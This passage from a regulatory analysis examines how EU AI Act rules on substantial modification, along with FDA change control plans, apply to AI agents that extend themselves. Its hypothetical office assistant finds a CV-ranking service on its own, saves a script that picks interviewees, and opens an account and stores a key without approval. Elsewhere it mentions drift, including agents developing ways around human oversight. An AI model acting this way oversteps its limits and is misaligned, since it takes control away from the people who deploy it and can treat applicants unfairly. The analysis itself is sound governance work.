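For change 4, the draft specifically exempts a system that finds interview times and sends reminders, because its role is purely logistical. But the assistant's scheduling service is the last step in a chain that ranks and selects people, so an assessor would have to classify the whole chain.

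Under Annex III, the assistant's legal class depends on its intended purpose, so classifying the changes by function does not settle it. If HR sees the rankings on day 26 and starts using them, a person has given the assistant a recruitment purpose. The case is harder if HR sees only the finished interview invitations. The only human decision is then to connect the applicant-tracking system on day 10, and whether that gave the assistant a recruitment purpose depends on what HR asked for. A request to "find us people to interview" probably would make it a recruitment system, even if HR never mentioned ranking, but a request to "keep our applicant records tidy" would not. Which organisation must then act is a separate question.

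### Whether the excluded uses still protect the provider

Under the draft guidelines, the value of the exclusion in the provider's terms depends on everything else that the provider has published.

If the sales page promises help "for every team, from finance to hiring", the exclusion would probably fail, and the assistant would have been high-risk from the day of its release. The provider's classification would then have already been wrong before the four changes. A vaguer promise, such as "handles any office task", is also dangerous if only the terms mention a limit, because the Commission expects limits to be consistent across all materials.

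If all the provider's materials describe the same four functions and explicitly exclude recruitment, HR's use of the assistant would fall outside the intended purpose, and the original classification would probably stand. This would still do little to help an applicant whom the script has passed over.

A further difficulty is that the assistant's harness can find and connect new services, which makes the excluded use feasible and arguably foreseeable. The draft mentions feasibility when it discusses systems without consistent limits, but it does not require providers to enforce their exclusions by technical means. CERRE raises a similar question about providers that forbid customers to turn a system into a high-risk one, and asks the Commission to clarify what technical safeguards, if any, these providers need. Until the Commission does, a provider would be wise to block the assistant from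 adding tools that evaluate people, because an authority may be more inclined to believe an exclusion that the product enforces.

### What a purpose statement should contain

Under the draft guidelines, providers should describe an agent's functions, scope and intended use unambiguously, and list each context if there are several. Such a description is enough to classify an agent at release, but to check later changes, it must also be specific enough for someone to notice when the agent no longer matches it. For example, "supports office productivity" is too vague because it would fit the assistant equally well on day 1 and day 40.

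The next table gives wording that would have worked better. The first three rows and the exclusions follow from the draft's tests. The rows on tools and additions are needed because the agent can extend itself.

| Element | Wording for the assistant | Changes that conflict with it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Keeps calendars, searches documents, reads mail and searches the web | All four |
| People affected | Employees and their business contacts, but not job applicants | All four |
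| Influence on decisions | Does not score, rank, filter or recommend people | 2 and 3 |
| Tools and accounts | The four named tools and one account, with write access only to the calendar | All four |
| Additions | The deployer may add tools from an approved list; the assistant may not add, write or register for any | 2, 3 and 4, and 1 if the tool is not on the list |
| Excluded uses | All uses in Annex III, including any part of recruitment, even filing applications | All four |
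| Class and reasons | Not high-risk, because no listed use is intended; no exemption claimed | The reasons fail from change 1 |

The last row is easy to leave out, but an assessor can use it to see which reasons to check again. Here, the provider's reason is that it intends no listed use. Once HR gives the assistant recruitment work, that reason no longer describes what the assistant does, even if an exemption would still keep it out of the high-risk class. If a provider relies on the exemption, the Commission expects its record to identify the condition that applies and explain why the system does not profile anyone. The assessor can then check a new tool against that condition.

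How broadly to state the intended purpose is partly a commercial decision. A broad statement covers more changes but may make the agent high-risk from the start. A narrow one keeps the agent in the lower risk class but conflicts more often with what customers want to do. For an agent that can connect its own tools, a narrow statement is usually better, because someone learns from each conflict that the agent has changed.

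The provider should date the statement and keep it with copies of the sales pages, terms and instructions from the same day, since these also help define the purpose. The deployer also needs a short statement listing the work it actually gives the agent. With this list, the company could have seen on day 10 that HR had started to use the assistant for hiring, which the provider's documents could not have shown.

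## Deciding whether a change is a substantial modification

A good purpose statement would show on day 10 that the office assistant had changed, but not whether the change had legal consequences. For high-risk systems, that depends on whether the change is a substantial modification, which means the provider can no longer rely on the original conformity assessment.

### The definition in Article 3(23)

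Under the European Commission's text of Article 3(23), a change to an AI system is a substantial modification if it meets three conditions:

- it happens after someone has placed the system on the market or put it into service;
- the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment;
- it affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, or it alters the intended purpose that the assessment covered.

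The requirements concern risk management, data, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, among other things. The definition does not specify who must make the change, so it can cover changes an agent makes to itself.

The Act is inconsistent about how certain the effect must be. Article 3(23) covers a change that affects compliance, whereas Recital 128, as Ferrario quotes it, covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. A recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it. The difference is large for an agent, because almost any new tool may affect accuracy or cybersecurity, but it could take weeks of use to show that one has.

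Whether a change counts as substantial also depends on whether the provider described and assessed it before release. If it did, the change is exempt, so the provider can decide strategically how broad to make its first assessment. CERRE points out that this scope determines how the work of re-assessment is later divided among the companies involved. A broad assessment takes more work at the start but leaves fewer changes to argue about.

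The definition of a substantial modification requires an assessed baseline, and the assistant did not have one when its provider sold it. Article 25(1)(c) applies instead to systems that are not high-risk, so adding the same CV-ranking tool could be a substantial modification of one product and a change of purpose in another.

### The product-safety test behind the definition

The idea comes from older EU product law. The Commission's *Blue Guide*, a handbook on that law, is not binding, but Nannini and colleagues report that national authorities rely on it heavily. Under its 2022 edition, a software change creates a new product if all of these statements are true:

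- the update modifies the product's original functions, type or performance, and the initial risk assessment did not anticipate this;
- the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased;
- someone makes the modified product available or puts it into service.

This works well for a thermostat whose manufacturer sends out new firmware. The update has a date and a version number, the manufacturer can compare the risks before and after it, and customers receive something new. Nannini and colleagues argue that each condition fits a gradually changing agent badly, a mismatch they call the deepest structural tension in the current framework. An agent that accumulates memories has no single moment of modification. Its risk may be hard to compare with the original level, because it now behaves outside the range that the first assessment describes. And nobody supplies the product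 again when one installation changes while running.

The criticism is persuasive for memory and learned habits but weaker for tools and accounts. Connecting a tool usually changes a configuration file at a particular time, and each of the assistant's four changes has a date. For tools and accounts, the difficulty is noticing the change and judging its effect. Article 3(23) also drops the condition that someone must make the modified system available again, which removes one of the three problems for high-risk AI systems.

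### What follows from a positive answer

A substantial modification leads to a new conformity assessment, and whoever made the change may also take over the provider's duties. A recruitment system doesn't need an outside body to assess it, so most of the work is testing and documentation.

According to CERRE, the Blue Guide does not require new tests or new documents for aspects of a product that a modification does not affect. For example, if a provider adds video analysis to a system that ranks CVs, it would have to test the video feature and its effect on the rankings, but could probably reuse its tests of how the system reads CVs.

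It is harder to say which aspects of an agent a new tool does not affect, because the agent can combine it with the old ones. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent with *k* tools can take up to *kⁿ* paths through a task of *n* steps. The assistant has up to 4⁵ = 1,024 paths through a five-step task at release, and up to 8⁵ = 32,768 by day 40. Most of these paths make no sense, so the realistic count is lower. Even so, old results may hold only in part. A test showing that the assistant reads mail accurately would still be valid on day 40, but a finding that its access to mail is harmless might not be, because that access may now help it open accounts.

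### Expected adaptation, continued learning and drift

An agent can behave differently without becoming a different system. Nannini and colleagues distinguish three ways its behaviour can change after release.

*Anticipated adaptation* includes choosing a tool from a documented list, learning from examples within one session, and looking up documents before answering. None of this changes the model or the system's structure. Such adaptation is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw it, tested it, documented it and assessed its risks.

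*Continued learning* happens when the agent's model itself changes, for example when the provider trains it further on conversations with users. It may be a substantial modification unless the provider planned for it and assessed it in advance.

*Emergent drift* is the hardest to judge. An agent might find an unexpected use for a tool, combine several tools to do work outside its documented purpose, accumulate memories that gradually change its behavior, or develop ways around human oversight. The provider did not plan these changes and may not know about them.

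The law firm Bristows adopts this classification and adds that all three "may look identical from the outside". A recruiter who sees different candidates on this week's shortlist cannot tell whether the assistant chose another approved search method, received a newly trained model or remembered a manager's complaint. Bristows recommends recording the agent's tools, permissions, memory and behaviour at the time of the assessment and comparing the live system with that record.

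The classification doesn't cover connecting a tool that was never on the documented list, which is the change that matters most for the assistant. Choosing a tool from the list is anticipated adaptation, and using existing tools in a new way is drift. Nannini and colleagues discuss connecting unlisted tools separately, as a gap in the draft technical standards. They observe that the conformity assessment may then describe an outdated set of tools, but they do not say whether the new connection is itself a substantial modification.

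### Criteria and layers of change

In a paper for CERRE, Schnurr fills part of this gap by proposing three criteria for official guidance, based on what changed and what effect it had. A change probably affects compliance if it adds functions that bring new or greater risks, significantly affects how well the system does its job, or significantly affects other required qualities, such as freedom from bias, robustness or how easily people can interpret its results. He also wants lists of example changes that do and don't count as substantial modifications, like the lists that already exist for medical software.

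To help people find changes that might meet these criteria, he divides them into four layers.

| Layer | Schnurr's examples | Possible example in an office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Further training, a new architecture, new types of data | The provider switches to a newer language model |
| System | External tools, data sources, agent scaffolding, revised system prompts | HR connects the applicant-tracking system |
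| Safeguards | Input and output filters, guardrails, safety thresholds | Someone removes a filter that hides applicants' ages |
| Organisation | Human oversight, responsibility for monitoring, transfers of control | Recruiters stop checking the shortlist |

The assistant's four changes all belong to the system layer but differ greatly in importance, so the layers are more useful as a checklist of where to look for changes than as a measure of seriousness. The layers also cover changes that a list of tools would miss. For example, if recruiters stop checking the shortlist, the software stays the same but human oversight, which the Act requires, becomes weaker.

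Schnurr applies the test to a retailer that buys a high-risk system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The HR department starts using it to judge employees for promotion, gives it their performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. If the first assessment did not cover these changes, they are likely to be a substantial modification.

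He considers several smaller changes less clear. The retailer might apply the system to all its job vacancies, retrain it on the latest twelve months of applications, or use the vendor's settings to alter the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. Extending the system to all vacancies looks like a clearer case than he suggests, because the intended purpose includes the specific context of use. The assessment covered entry-level shop jobs, so ranking candidates for head of finance is a different purpose. Changes to the settings are harder to classify, because the vendor must have foreseen that customers would adjust the settings it supplied, but may not have assessed the system at every setting.

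A change to one system can also make another go wrong. In another of Schnurr's examples, one AI system in a hospital scores patients' risk before surgery, and a second uses the score to set the threshold for alarms on the ward. The provider of the first system recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, which improves its accuracy for elderly patients. The alarms may now work less well, because a given score no longer indicates the same risk as it did when the alarm system was tested. Neither system has clearly undergone a substantial modification, yet the risk to patients has changed. An agent that relies on an outside ranking service has the same weakness, since the service's owner can update it without changing the agent.

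### The parallel test for cybersecurity

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers connected hardware and software, has an almost identical concept. As CERRE describes it, a change after release is a substantial modification if it affects the product's compliance with the cybersecurity requirements or changes the purpose for which it was assessed. Under the Commission's draft guidance, whether a software update qualifies depends mainly on whether it brings new or greater risks that the original risk assessment did not anticipate. Someone deciding this should ask whether the update adds new routes for attackers, makes new kinds of attack possible, or changes the probability or impact of known risks.

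These questions are more concrete than anything available for the AI Act, and they suit some agent changes. For example, the assistant's scheduling account has a stored key that an attacker could steal. But the script that picks interviewees might raise no cybersecurity concern, even though it could treat hundreds of applicants unfairly. CERRE therefore recommends borrowing the guidance's method rather than its thresholds. The laws also overlap only in part. Nannini and colleagues note that the Cyber Resilience Act may not cover an agent sold purely as a web service.

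### When a changed system becomes a new one

Recital 128 calls a substantially modified system "a new AI system", which raises the question of what made it the same system before. Ferrario proposes a philosophical test with three elements: the system's function (*F*), the requirements that define proper functioning in its context (*R*), and the level to which it meets them (*L*). A system at time *t₁* is still the same system at time *t₂* only if

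F(t₁) = F(t₂), R(t₁) = R(t₂) and L(t₁) = L(t₂)

In the hospital triage case described earlier, this test supports the clinicians. The provider altered *R* by adding fairness rules and a new kind of explanation, and the repeated retraining suggests that *L* had dropped. Unless the provider had planned for these changes, the system no longer counts as the one it certified.

Read strictly, the equation for *L* implies that a system becomes a new one whenever its accuracy changes by even a fraction of a per cent. Ferrario avoids this by combining measures such as accuracy, safety and fairness into one score with a few broad levels. Small fluctuations stay within a level, and the provider considers a new assessment only when the score falls to a lower level, for instance from high to medium.

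This would make the test more predictable, but a combined score can hide an important decline in one quality. An assistant might become much more reliable at booking interviews and less fair in choosing whom to interview, without any change in its overall score. Ferrario accepts that a temporary decline in one quality may be tolerable if the others remain high, and wants providers to publish and justify their weightings. The Act, however, sets its requirements separately, so good accuracy does not make up for poor human oversight. A change in the score could usefully trigger a re-assessment, but a stable score should not be enough to rule one out.

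Ferrario also finds that the Act has no criterion for deciding whether two copies of a stand-alone high-risk system count as the same system at a given moment. This is a practical problem for agents that add their own tools. Every customer receives the same assistant on release day, but by day 40 one company's copy has eight tools and another's may still have four. A test result or incident report from one copy may not apply to the other.

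### Too many re-assessments or too few

Agents in one benchmark saved code files in most of their tasks. If each file counted as a new tool, and every new tool were a substantial modification, a provider might have to repeat the conformity assessment several times a day, which no provider could do. CERRE warns that reading "substantial modification" very broadly would discourage providers from improving their systems. Such a reading could also delay security fixes, although the Blue Guide allows providers to treat updates and repairs as maintenance if they do not affect compliance.

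If no new tool counted as a substantial modification, an agent assessed for comparing CVs could start choosing interviewees and writing to applicants' records while its provider still relied on the original assessment. Ferrario expects some providers to exploit vague rules in this way, because a new assessment is expensive and disrupts their business.

Article 3(23) avoids both extremes in principle, because it depends on a change's effects and not on the number of tools. A temporary script that adds up a column of figures affects neither compliance nor intended purpose, so it is not a substantial modification. Each new tool still needs some assessment to establish its effects, but a first check can be much shorter than a conformity assessment. It can cover whether the tool brings a new task or affects new people, whether it can alter anything outside the agent, what its account permits,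 and whether a person still approves the result. If all the answers match the original assessment, a deeper examination is rarely worth the effort. The check would not catch the hospital alarms case, because the change happened in someone else's system.

A provider could also let a large change happen in small steps that each seem harmless. Article 3(23) offers some protection because it refers to what the provider foresaw in the *initial* conformity assessment. The natural comparison is therefore between the present system and the one originally assessed, rather than its previous version. But the article also uses the singular "a change", so a provider could argue that each step needs its own comparison. Schnurr suggests periodically reviewing accumulated small updates as a further safeguard.

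### Whether agents with untraceable drift can be sold

Nannini and colleagues make a stronger claim, that providers cannot currently place high-risk agents with untraceable drift on the EU market. They argue that a provider who cannot detect drift cannot show that the agent still behaves as assessed, and therefore fails the Act's requirements on logging, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, and its duty to monitor the system after release. They do not argue that all drift is a substantial modification.

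The paper called this "the current legal position" in April 2026, before the high-risk requirements applied. It also said that these duties would start in August 2026 and warned that negotiations might move the date. The Digital Omnibus then postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). For a recruitment agent, the duties now start on 2 December 2027, so the claim can at best describe the law from then. The amendment did not weaken the underlying rule. Its official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), replaces the third paragraph of Article 43 but not the fourth, which requires a new assessment after a substantial modification.

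As a prediction, the claim is reasonable for an agent whose provider keeps no usable record of its tools, memory and permissions, because human oversight means little if nobody can find out how the agent has changed. The claim is less convincing for agents that vary but leave a record. The Act does not require identical outputs, and Nannini and colleagues themselves say that a provider need not solve every problem of reproducibility and logging before release, as long as it has addressed them as far as the requirements demand. It is uncertain how far that is. They also note that researchers have not yet published suitable methods for testing drift in systems of several agents, so a strict reading might exclude even careful providers. A provider can reduce the problem by clearing the agent's memory between tasks and fixing its list of tools, though this removes some of what customers pay for.

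### The missing guidance and a narrower rule in Colorado

Official guidance could settle many of these disputes, but the European Commission does not appear to have adopted any by early December 2026. The Commission's *Article 96* requires it to write guidelines on substantial modification but sets no deadline. A provision added by the Digital Omnibus does set one, 1 August 2027, for separate guidelines on regulated products. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists the substantial modification guidelines among the Commission's planned documents, and in June CERRE still described them as forthcoming. Until they appear, a provider should write down how it applied the test and why, especially when it decides that a change was not substantial.

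Colorado's 2024 AI law, Senate Bill 24-205, used a narrower test. It defined an "intentional and substantial modification" as a deliberate change that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. HR's decision to connect the applicant-tracking system was deliberate, so it would count if it created such a risk. If the agent finds a ranking service unprompted, it is much less clear that the company has made a deliberate change. The EU's definition does not require anyone to intend the change. The Colorado legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 and continued to debate its contents, so companies should check the current statute before relying on this wording.

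### Applying the test to the assistant

The assistant was sold without a conformity assessment, so none of its four changes can be a substantial modification. If the high-risk rules apply, it needs a first assessment once someone has given it a recruitment purpose. That assessment should cover the assistant as it is at that point, including the script and the scheduling account if they already exist.

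The test becomes useful if the facts change slightly. Suppose the provider had advertised the assistant for office work and for comparing applications that recruiters give it, accepted that this made it high-risk, and completed a conformity assessment. The assessment covered the four original tools, assumed that recruiters would choose whom to interview, and did not provide for any additions.

| Change | For a substantial modification | Against | Likely answer |
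|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Applicant-tracking system | The assistant can now alter applicants' records | It handles the same applications, which merely arrive by another route | Open |
| 2. CV-ranking service | The provider has never tested the service for accuracy or bias | Ranking is close to the comparison already assessed | Yes |
| 3. Script that picks interviewees | A script now makes the recruiters' choice | A recruiter might still approve every name | Yes, unless recruiters really decide |
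| 4. Outside scheduling service | A new account and a stored key create a security risk | Arranging meetings was always part of the purpose | Open |

Whether Change 1 is a substantial modification depends mainly on the write access. If the assistant can only read applications, the connection saves recruiters some copying and may have little effect on compliance. If it can mark people as rejected, a mistake that a recruiter would once have noticed in a summary can remove an applicant from the process. The new account also gives the assistant access to every applicant's data, not just the files a recruiter chose to share. Given the access HR granted, Change 1 is more likely than not a substantial modification.

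For change 2, the provider could argue that the intended purpose is unchanged, because comparing and ranking applicants both fall under the same listed use. Schnurr considers an expansion within one listed use a grey area. But the provider would also have to show that compliance was unaffected, which is much harder. The assistant's accuracy and fairness now depend on an outside service that the provider did not choose and has not examined. Even if the service's own provider has had it assessed, that assessment would not cover how the assistant uses the service's results.

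In change 3, even a trivial script would replace the human decision that the original assessment relied on. If recruiters review the list, have enough time to do so and sometimes change it, the provider can argue that oversight remains effective. This argument would not hold if recruiters just pressed a button without looking at the list.

Change 4 is the hardest to decide. Booking interviews is ordinary office work and affects applicants much less than choosing them. The stronger reason for a new assessment is that the assistant opened an account and stored a key without approval, which the original assessment did not consider. The effect on cybersecurity may be small if the account can only create bookings and the company can cancel the key. But if the assistant could open more accounts in the same way, the provider should re-assess that ability rather than examine each account separately.

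The assistant's memory could create a clearer case than the two open ones. If the assistant learned a bias against applicants with career gaps from a manager's corrections, that would directly affect compliance, so the provider would have strong grounds for treating the change as a substantial modification.

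## Approving a range of changes in advance

A provider can avoid some disputes about substantial modification by describing likely changes before release and covering them in the first conformity assessment. This is difficult for an agent, because nobody can list every tool and account that a customer or the agent might add. The provider would instead have to approve a range of changes, with limits on what a new tool may do and tests it must pass.

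### Whether Article 43(4) covers new tools

Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but makes an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. A change to such a system or its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider predetermined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. CERRE gives the example of a system that learns from users' feedback. Its performance may change without a new assessment, but only within the limits set in the risk assessment.

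An agent that connects a calendar tool has not learned anything in this sense. Its model is unchanged, so the exception, read literally, would not cover it. The exception more plausibly covers an agent that saves skills or memories, because that agent carries lessons from one task into the next.

This may matter little in practice, because the definition of a substantial modification already leaves out changes that the provider foresaw or planned, whether or not the system learns. CERRE treats the two as separate grounds when a vendor replaces the model inside a recruitment system, asking whether the initial assessment anticipated the update or whether the exception for continued learning applies. The exception would not be redundant on this reading, because it also makes clear that gradual changes in performance can count as planned, even though no provider could list them one by one. For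 an agent that adds tools without learning, the definition is the safer basis.

It is less clear how precisely the provider must foresee a change. A provider that names and tests a particular scheduling service in its assessment has clearly foreseen it. But if the assessment allows "any productivity tool", the provider has foreseen very little, because it cannot have examined what such tools would do.

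Both grounds also depend on an initial conformity assessment, so the office assistant's provider cannot use either, because it sold the assistant as not high-risk. The provider could still put an approved range of changes in its contract to control what customers add, but this would not change the assistant's legal class.

### The American plan for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed procedure for approving changes in advance. A manufacturer normally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A December 2022 law lets it include a predetermined change control plan in its application. If FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change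 Control Plan* (2024) explains in detail the three parts that a plan for AI software should contain. The latest version, from August 2025, keeps the same three parts.

The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and the reason for it. The manufacturer states how often it expects to make changes, whether people or software will make them, and whether every copy of the device will change in the same way. FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. It will consider changes that software makes automatically, and suggests that manufacturers set guardrails to define the range of those changes.

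In the *modification protocol*, the manufacturer explains how it will make and test each change. The protocol covers data, any retraining, performance evaluation and release of the update, and it sets the acceptance criteria in advance. The manufacturer compares the changed device with both the original and the most recent version, which helps catch a decline in performance spread over many small updates. If a change fails its tests and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it must record the failure and abandon the change. FDA also asks whether the manufacturer has criteria for returning devices to an earlier version.

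The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, the effects of the changes on one another, and their cumulative effect. An agent's provider would need this part most, because an agent can combine its tools.

A plan cannot cover changes that take a device outside its intended use. A manufacturer that departs from its plan will probably have to apply again, and selling the changed device without doing so generally breaks US law. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new application too.

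### An official example with smartphones

One of FDA's hypothetical examples is software that helps primary healthcare providers diagnose skin lesions from photographs. The manufacturer has validated the software with one camera, and its plan allows other phones and tablets if their cameras meet a minimum specification and the software reaches a minimum performance in a specified test.

The manufacturer later finds two more phones that satisfy both conditions, so it can add them without a new application. It would have to apply again to use a thermographic camera, which records heat, because the plan does not cover that technology. The same is true of offering the software directly to patients, which brings risks the plan does not address.

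This plan is a useful model for agents because it approves phones by specification rather than by name. A provider could similarly allow any calendar tool that stays within stated permissions and passes certain tests. But a camera's specification stays the same after the manufacturer tests it, whereas the owner of an online service can change what the service does overnight. An approved range for an agent must therefore also address changes to tools that are already connected.

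In two more of FDA's examples, a manufacturer starts with a planned change but ends up outside the plan. In one, the manufacturer retrains a patient monitor to improve its detection of physiological instability and finds that the monitor can now also predict instability. Claiming this ability requires a new application, because the plan contained no way to test it. In the other, the manufacturer of ventilator software makes a planned change but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. An agent's provider should expect the first problem often, because a tool added for one task may be useful for many others.

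### Limited experience with the plans

Few manufacturers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports on research that found plans for 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. Of those plans, 72% reported all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, a plan for notifying users and an impact assessment. The researchers could not tell why more manufacturers did not use the plans. Low use leaves little experience to learn from, but it does not show that the plans work badly.

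Regulators are nevertheless extending the idea. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists final guidance on such plans for medical devices in general, and RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised its own principles.

Nobody appears to have used such a plan for an authorised device that runs on a language model. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, FDA does not seem to have authorised any device based on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or other content. FDA asked for comments on how to regulate these devices in an August 2026 discussion paper. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating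 a Moving Target* that some of the paper's 26 questions are about agents.

*FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that FDA thinks generative AI may have too many possible inputs and outputs for anyone to test a representative sample. Office agents have the same problem. FDA is considering whether to evaluate the finished device as configured for use, rather than only the underlying model. This is sensible for an agent at release, but every added tool produces another configuration, so the evaluation would also have to cover the permitted additions.

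### A simulated test for an agent that edits itself

Akhtyamov's credit-screening simulation offers some evidence on how an approved range might work when software makes the changes. The agent flags or clears alerts about people who own companies. At first, it should flag an alert if it is of a relevant type and the person's stake, measured at the first layer of ownership, is at least 25%. A regulator then reinterprets the rule by raising the threshold, excluding some types of alert or requiring the agent to calculate the stake along the whole chain of ownership. Under each new interpretation, the old agent flags too many people.

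The agent may edit only its instructions and tool logic. In the simulation, it can change the threshold, change which types of alert count, or switch between two ready-made ownership checks. The agent follows a fixed rule with a 2% random error. The proposer, the program that suggests edits, picks them at random from a set list, and neither it nor the agent is a language model.

An admission test compares each proposed version with the current one on past cases and accepts it only if it meets both of these conditions:

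(b − c)/n − 1.96 × SE > 0

r ≤ 0.005

Here *n* is the number of cases in which the type of error that prompted the edit could occur. The edit corrects that error in *b* cases and introduces it in *c* cases, and SE is the standard error of the resulting improvement. The first condition requires an improvement that is unlikely to be due to chance. The second limits *r*, the share of correctly handled cases that the edit would make wrong.

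In one run, the proposer suggested ignoring formal designations, one of the types of alert. This would have removed 287 false alarms and added only four, so it easily met the first condition. But it would also have made 864 of 6,696 correct answers (12.9%) wrong, so it failed the test.

Over 90 runs, the test admitted 144 of 7,449 proposed changes, and none of the 144 increased the error on cases the test had not used. When the system accepted any edit that reduced the visible errors, it admitted 309 harmful changes. Analysts reviewed every flagged case but only 5% of cleared ones, so they saw all the false alarms but few of the missed cases. In one group of runs without the test, the agent missed an average of 79.7% of the cases it should have flagged, yet its false alarm rate was as low as a correctly updated agent's.

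Recruiters have the same blind spot, because they meet the unsuitable people an assistant invites but rarely hear about the good applicants it passes over. A provider that relied on recruiters' complaints to approve changes could end up with an assistant that invites very few people. The provider therefore needs test applications with known correct answers, including some from strong applicants who are easy to overlook.

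These answers also have to be up to date. When Akhtyamov kept the labels from the old rule, the test rejected all 8,490 proposed changes, including 470 proposals of the exactly correct version, because every correct repair looked like a mistake. Before the agent could adapt, someone had to write the new rule in a form that a computer could use to relabel the old cases. A company that changes its hiring criteria would have to update its test applications in the same way.

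The test sometimes blocked correct changes even with current labels. In the most severe version of the ownership-chain problem, the correct repair altered so many answers that random errors alone could exceed the 0.5% limit, and the agent recovered in only five of ten runs. With a limit of 1%, it recovered in all ten. No harmful change passed at either limit, so the experiment could not measure how much protection the stricter limit added, and it does not show that 1% is safe.

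The absence of harmful changes is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the held-out cases came from the same stream as the test cases and were labelled by the same rule, so almost any edit that passed on one set would pass on the other. The 309 harmful changes admitted without the test are more informative, although their number depends on Akhtyamov's assumption that missed cases are much harder to see. The data were synthetic, contained no protected characteristics such as sex or ethnicity, and involved only one change of rule at a time. A language model could also propose free-text edits that are not on any list, and Akhtyamov plans to test this next.

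Akhtyamov argues that a provider could make the changes predetermined under Article 43(4) by putting the list of possible edits and the admission test in its technical documentation. The argument is convincing for an agent that chooses from a closed list, although no regulator has reviewed it. The approach would not work for an agent that can install anything it finds in a public registry, because the provider could not describe the possible changes in advance.

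### A draft range for the office assistant

An approved range of changes would have legal effect for the version of the assistant whose provider completed a conformity assessment after accepting that comparing applications made the assistant high-risk. In that version, recruiters supply the applications and decide whom to interview. The draft below combines the FDA's three parts with the closed list and admission test from the simulation. Its numbers are illustrative.

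| Element | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Tool types | Calendars, room booking, interview scheduling, document search and reading applicant records, from a catalogue of ten tools that the provider has tested. No tool that scores, ranks, filters or rejects people. |
| Who may add them | A named administrator at the company, with at most three catalogue tools connected at once. The assistant may write temporary scripts for arithmetic and formatting, which the harness deletes after each task. |
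| Data | Office documents, calendars and applications for vacancies that a recruiter has opened. An outside service may receive only an applicant's name, email address and interview time. |
| Write access | Calendar entries and bookings that a person can cancel. Read-only access to everything else. |
| Accounts | The administrator opens each account, grants only the permissions the tool needs and renews them every 90 days. The assistant may not open accounts or store keys. |
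| Tests before use | The assistant repeats a fixed set of office tasks and application comparisons with all its tools connected. No more than 0.5% of previously correct results may become wrong, no group of applicants may fare significantly worse, and the assistant may not take any forbidden action. |
| Withdrawal | The administrator disconnects a tool if it fails a test, changes its functions or permissions, or sends data outside these limits. The range stops applying if recruiters no longer make the decisions or the provider changes the model. |

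The 0.5% limit applies to ordinary mistakes, such as booking the wrong room. It would be far too high for forbidden actions, such as sending CVs to an unknown company, so the draft sets their limit at zero.

The provider should also build these limits into the harness. It could remove the functions for searching registries and saving scripts, and keep the keys where the assistant can use them but not read or copy them. Otherwise the assistant's permissions would still let it do much more than the approved range covers.

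None of the assistant's four changes fits within this range, but the company could have made two of them differently so that they fit.

| Change | Why it falls outside | How it could fall inside |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Applicant-tracking system | HR gave the assistant write access to applicants' records | The administrator connects a catalogue tool with read-only access to open vacancies |
| 2. CV-ranking service | It ranks people, and the assistant found it in a public registry | It could not, because the range excludes all such tools |
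| 3. Script that picks interviewees | It makes the recruiters' decision, and the assistant saved it | It could not, although a temporary script that counts applications would be inside |
| 4. Outside scheduling service | The assistant opened the account and stored the key | The administrator chooses a service from the catalogue and opens the account |

A room-booking tool from the catalogue would fall inside the range if it passed the tests, so the company could connect it without asking for a new conformity assessment. For a change outside the range, the provider still has to apply the usual criteria to decide whether it is a substantial modification.

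### How wide to make the range

Approving a wide range avoids later re-assessments, but the provider has to test the range as a whole. A catalogue of ten optional tools allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of tools, and a catalogue of twenty allows more than a million. The draft's limit of three tools at a time reduces the ten-tool catalogue to 176 sets, which a provider could plausibly test automatically before release. There are more cases to test than sets, however, because each tool may have several permission settings and the assistant can use the tools in many different orders.

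The provider can also reduce the work by restricting what the tools may do. A combination of tools is most dangerous when one can read private data and another can send it out. If outside services can receive only a name, an email address and an interview time, many combinations become less dangerous and need less testing. FDA similarly notes that more comprehensive testing may support a broader set of changes.

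If the range were very narrow and allowed only one named calendar, the provider might have to examine a new case whenever a customer used a different one. Busy customers might also ignore the range and connect other tools anyway. For agents, advance approval probably best suits common tools with similar functions, limited permissions and effects that a person can reverse.

Even a change within a well-tested range may disrupt other systems that rely on the agent, such as the ward alarms in CERRE's hospital example. FDA asks manufacturers to consider testing software together with other equipment that uses its output. The assistant's provider should likewise check whether a new scheduling tool changes the records that the company's payroll or security systems read.

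The American and European procedures also differ in who judges whether the range is too wide. FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before authorising it and can refuse one that is too vague. Under the AI Act, the provider of a recruitment system carries out its own conformity assessment, so it could approve far too wide a range and face no objection until an authority investigates. Someone outside the product team should therefore try to find a harmful set of tools that the draft range would allow. If they find one, the provider should narrow the range or add a test that would catch that set.

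## Checking whether the model developer's assessment still applies

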